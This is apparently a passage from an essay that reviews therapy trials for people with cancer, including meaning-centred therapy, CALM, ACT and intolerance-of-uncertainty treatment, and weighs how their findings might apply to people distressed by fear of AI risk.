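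In *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Meaning‐Making Intervention (MMi)*, published in March 2026, Henry, Cohen and colleagues tested whether a brief therapy helps more than visits from an empathic listener. They assigned 239 people newly diagnosed with advanced cancer to three or four therapy sessions about the meaning of their illness and their lives, to visits from a listener, or to usual care. The listeners had no professional background in health care and avoided discussing meaning. At two, four and six months, the groups didn't clearly differ in meaning, distress or quality of life. The trial recruited only half as many people as planned, but its results are consistent with at most a small benefit, about a third of a standard deviation on the measure of meaning.

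| Trial | Therapy | Compared with | Depression | Anxiety or fear of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breitbart's team, 253 people | Meaning-centred groups | Support groups | Improved more | No clear difference |
| Rodin and colleagues, 305 people | CALM | Usual care | Slightly lower | Less fear of death only in those with moderate fear at the start |
| German trial, 206 people | CALM | Ordinary counselling | No clear difference | No clear difference |
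| Henry and colleagues, 239 people | Meaning-making sessions | A listener, or usual care | No clear difference on a combined measure of depression and anxiety | No clear difference on the same measure |

Patients in Montreal who received sympathetic listening did no better than those who received usual care, so listening may not account for most of the benefit of therapy. The results may have differed from those in Germany because patients had to be distressed to join the German trial but not the Montreal one, so many in Montreal may have had little to gain. A safety organisation that offers therapy to all its staff might similarly see no average benefit, even if the therapy helps those who are struggling.

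These therapies also seem to help with despair more reliably than with fear. The New York and Toronto trials improved depression without clearly reducing anxiety overall, as did the Swedish ClimateCope trial. *Spiritual Care in Serious Illness* cites a meta-analysis in which meaning-centred therapies reduced anxiety, but by less than they increased people's sense of meaning. Someone who has lost interest in the future because of AI might therefore gain more from these therapies than someone whose heart races every night.

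### Fear that cancer will return

Patients with advanced cancer usually know that they will die of it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% is more like a person who has finished treatment and feels well but whose cancer could come back. Checking for lumps every hour doesn't make that person safer, though skipping a scan would be foolish.

*Effectiveness Comparisons of Various Psychological Therapies for Fear of Cancer Recurrence* combined 61 trials with 6,932 patients. Cognitive behavioral therapy reduced fear of recurrence by 0.71 standard deviations compared with control groups, and mindfulness-based therapies reduced it by 0.90. Longer courses and in-person sessions seemed to help more. Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM) ranked above both therapies, with effects of 1.78 or more. However, Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of CALM on this fear in three trials, whose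 results varied enormously.

I think these trials are the most useful for most people with AI risk distress, because they show that fear of a real threat can diminish while the threat remains. Bennett, Sharpe and Boyse (2025) reviewed 41 studies in *A meta-analysis of death anxiety in people living with or beyond cancer* and also found a strong association between fear of recurrence and fear of death. The comparison with AI risk is imperfect, because a cancer survivor's risk often falls with each healthy year and regular scans give her results she can trust. Another year without an AI catastrophe may bring more powerful models, and no equivalent test can show whether they are safe.

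### Learning to bear uncertainty

Intolerance of uncertainty is a lasting difficulty enduring the distress of not knowing. *Bidirectional relationships between intolerance of uncertainty and generalized anxiety among adolescents* summarises the theory that this intolerance keeps worry going, partly because people who have it come to see worrying as useful and avoid facing what they fear. The paper cites experiments in which raising or lowering people's intolerance of uncertainty changed how much they worried.

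The exercises that Marta tried, such as sending an email without rereading it, come from therapy built on this theory. In 2022 Michel Dugas and his colleagues published a trial of such exercises in 60 adults with generalised anxiety disorder. Those who did them improved more than those on a waiting list. This result supports the method, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the method works better than other good therapies.

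In an earlier Dutch trial, Colin van der Heiden and colleagues assigned 126 patients to therapy for intolerance of uncertainty, metacognitive therapy or a waiting list. Metacognitive therapy changes people's beliefs about worrying, such as "worrying keeps me prepared". Both therapies worked much better than waiting, and metacognitive therapy worked somewhat better than therapy for intolerance of uncertainty. *Intolerance-of-uncertainty therapy versus metacognitive therapy for generalized anxiety disorder* (af Winklerfelt Hammarberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a later pilot of the same comparison in Swedish primary care.

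An online version might reach people who live far from a specialist. In *Initial effectiveness of an ICBT-protocol for GAD in psychiatric care*, a small group of psychiatric patients took a shortened online course aimed at uncertainty. Their intolerance of uncertainty fell by 0.7 standard deviations and their worry by 0.76, but the study had no control group.

Someone who worries only about extinction may already be comfortable with everyday uncertainties, such as sending an email without rereading it. They would have to practise on uncertainties about AI instead, as Marta did when she waited until morning to read the news about a new model. The trials don't show whether this works as well as practising on everyday worries.

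### Trials of acceptance and commitment therapy

ACT seems well suited to AI risk distress because it doesn't try to disprove frightening thoughts. *The role of psychological flexibility in relation to health outcomes* explains that ACT also rejects the assumption that great distress must be a sign of illness. A person who thinks fear is a sane response to AI may find ACT easier to accept than a therapy that treats the fear as irrational.

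In 2020 Andrew Gloster and colleagues reviewed 20 meta-analyses of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) for other conditions, covering 133 studies and 12,477 people. ACT helped with anxiety, depression and several other problems. It was generally better than a waiting list or usual care, but not generally better than cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). Someone distressed by AI risk who finds a good CBT therapist nearby therefore has little reason to wait for ACT, provided the therapist doesn't insist on disputing the risk.

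Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) has also reduced distress in people with cancer. *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 trials from six countries, with 711 participants. *The role of psychological flexibility* also cites a review of eight studies, covering 488 people with advanced cancer, in which ACT reduced anxiety, depression and distress and improved quality of life. These patients were facing death, so the benefits can't have depended on learning that they were safe. But the 16 trials averaged only 44 people each, and trials that small often overstate a therapy's benefits.

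### How far a cancer patient resembles someone afraid of AI

People who fear that AI may kill them within ten years may have to cope with not being believed as well as with the fear. If they had advanced cancer, nobody would doubt the diagnosis. Their employer would give them leave, their family would bring meals, and the hospital might have a social worker. When they talk about AI, the same family may say they have been reading too much online.

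This difference could make therapy more or less effective for her. The patients in Montreal attended hospitals that already had psychologists, social workers and volunteers, so extra visits may have added little. A person whom nobody takes seriously might gain more from an hour with a sympathetic therapist. She might also gain nothing if the therapist visibly shares her sister's opinion.

Methods that change how people respond to fear, such as checking less, postponing worry and acting on their values, are the most likely to carry over to people distressed by AI risk. They don't depend on a diagnosis or on anyone else's agreement, and the recurrence trials suggest that they can work when the threat is real. Talking openly about death probably carries over too, though there is less evidence for it. Oberth and colleagues cite interviews with 12 women with advanced cancer, most of whom found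 such talk a relief.

Work on legacy may not carry over to people who fear extinction from AI. In meaning-centred therapy, patients consider what they will leave behind, and dignity therapy, another treatment for people near death, usually produces a written record for the family. Besides lower depression, the clearest lasting benefit of CALM was that patients felt better prepared for the end of life, which includes having their finances settled and their family ready. All of this assumes that someone will outlive the patient. A father with cancer can record stories for his daughter to hear when she is grown, but a father who fears extinction imagines her dying too. He could still give her the stories now, since their value to her doesn't depend on her growing old.

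Preparing for death also makes more sense for people who think AI is likely to kill them. Two-thirds of the patients in the Toronto trial had died within a year of its end, so they had good reason to prepare. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% can learn more from the cancer survivors.

Finally, the questionnaires in these trials mostly measure fear of one's own death. A mother who has accepted that she will die could score low and still lie awake worrying about what AI might do to her children. Someone who dreads mass suffering more than death could also score low. Even a large fall in death anxiety might not relieve the worst of these people's fear, so a therapist would have to ask what they are afraid of before choosing any of these treatments.
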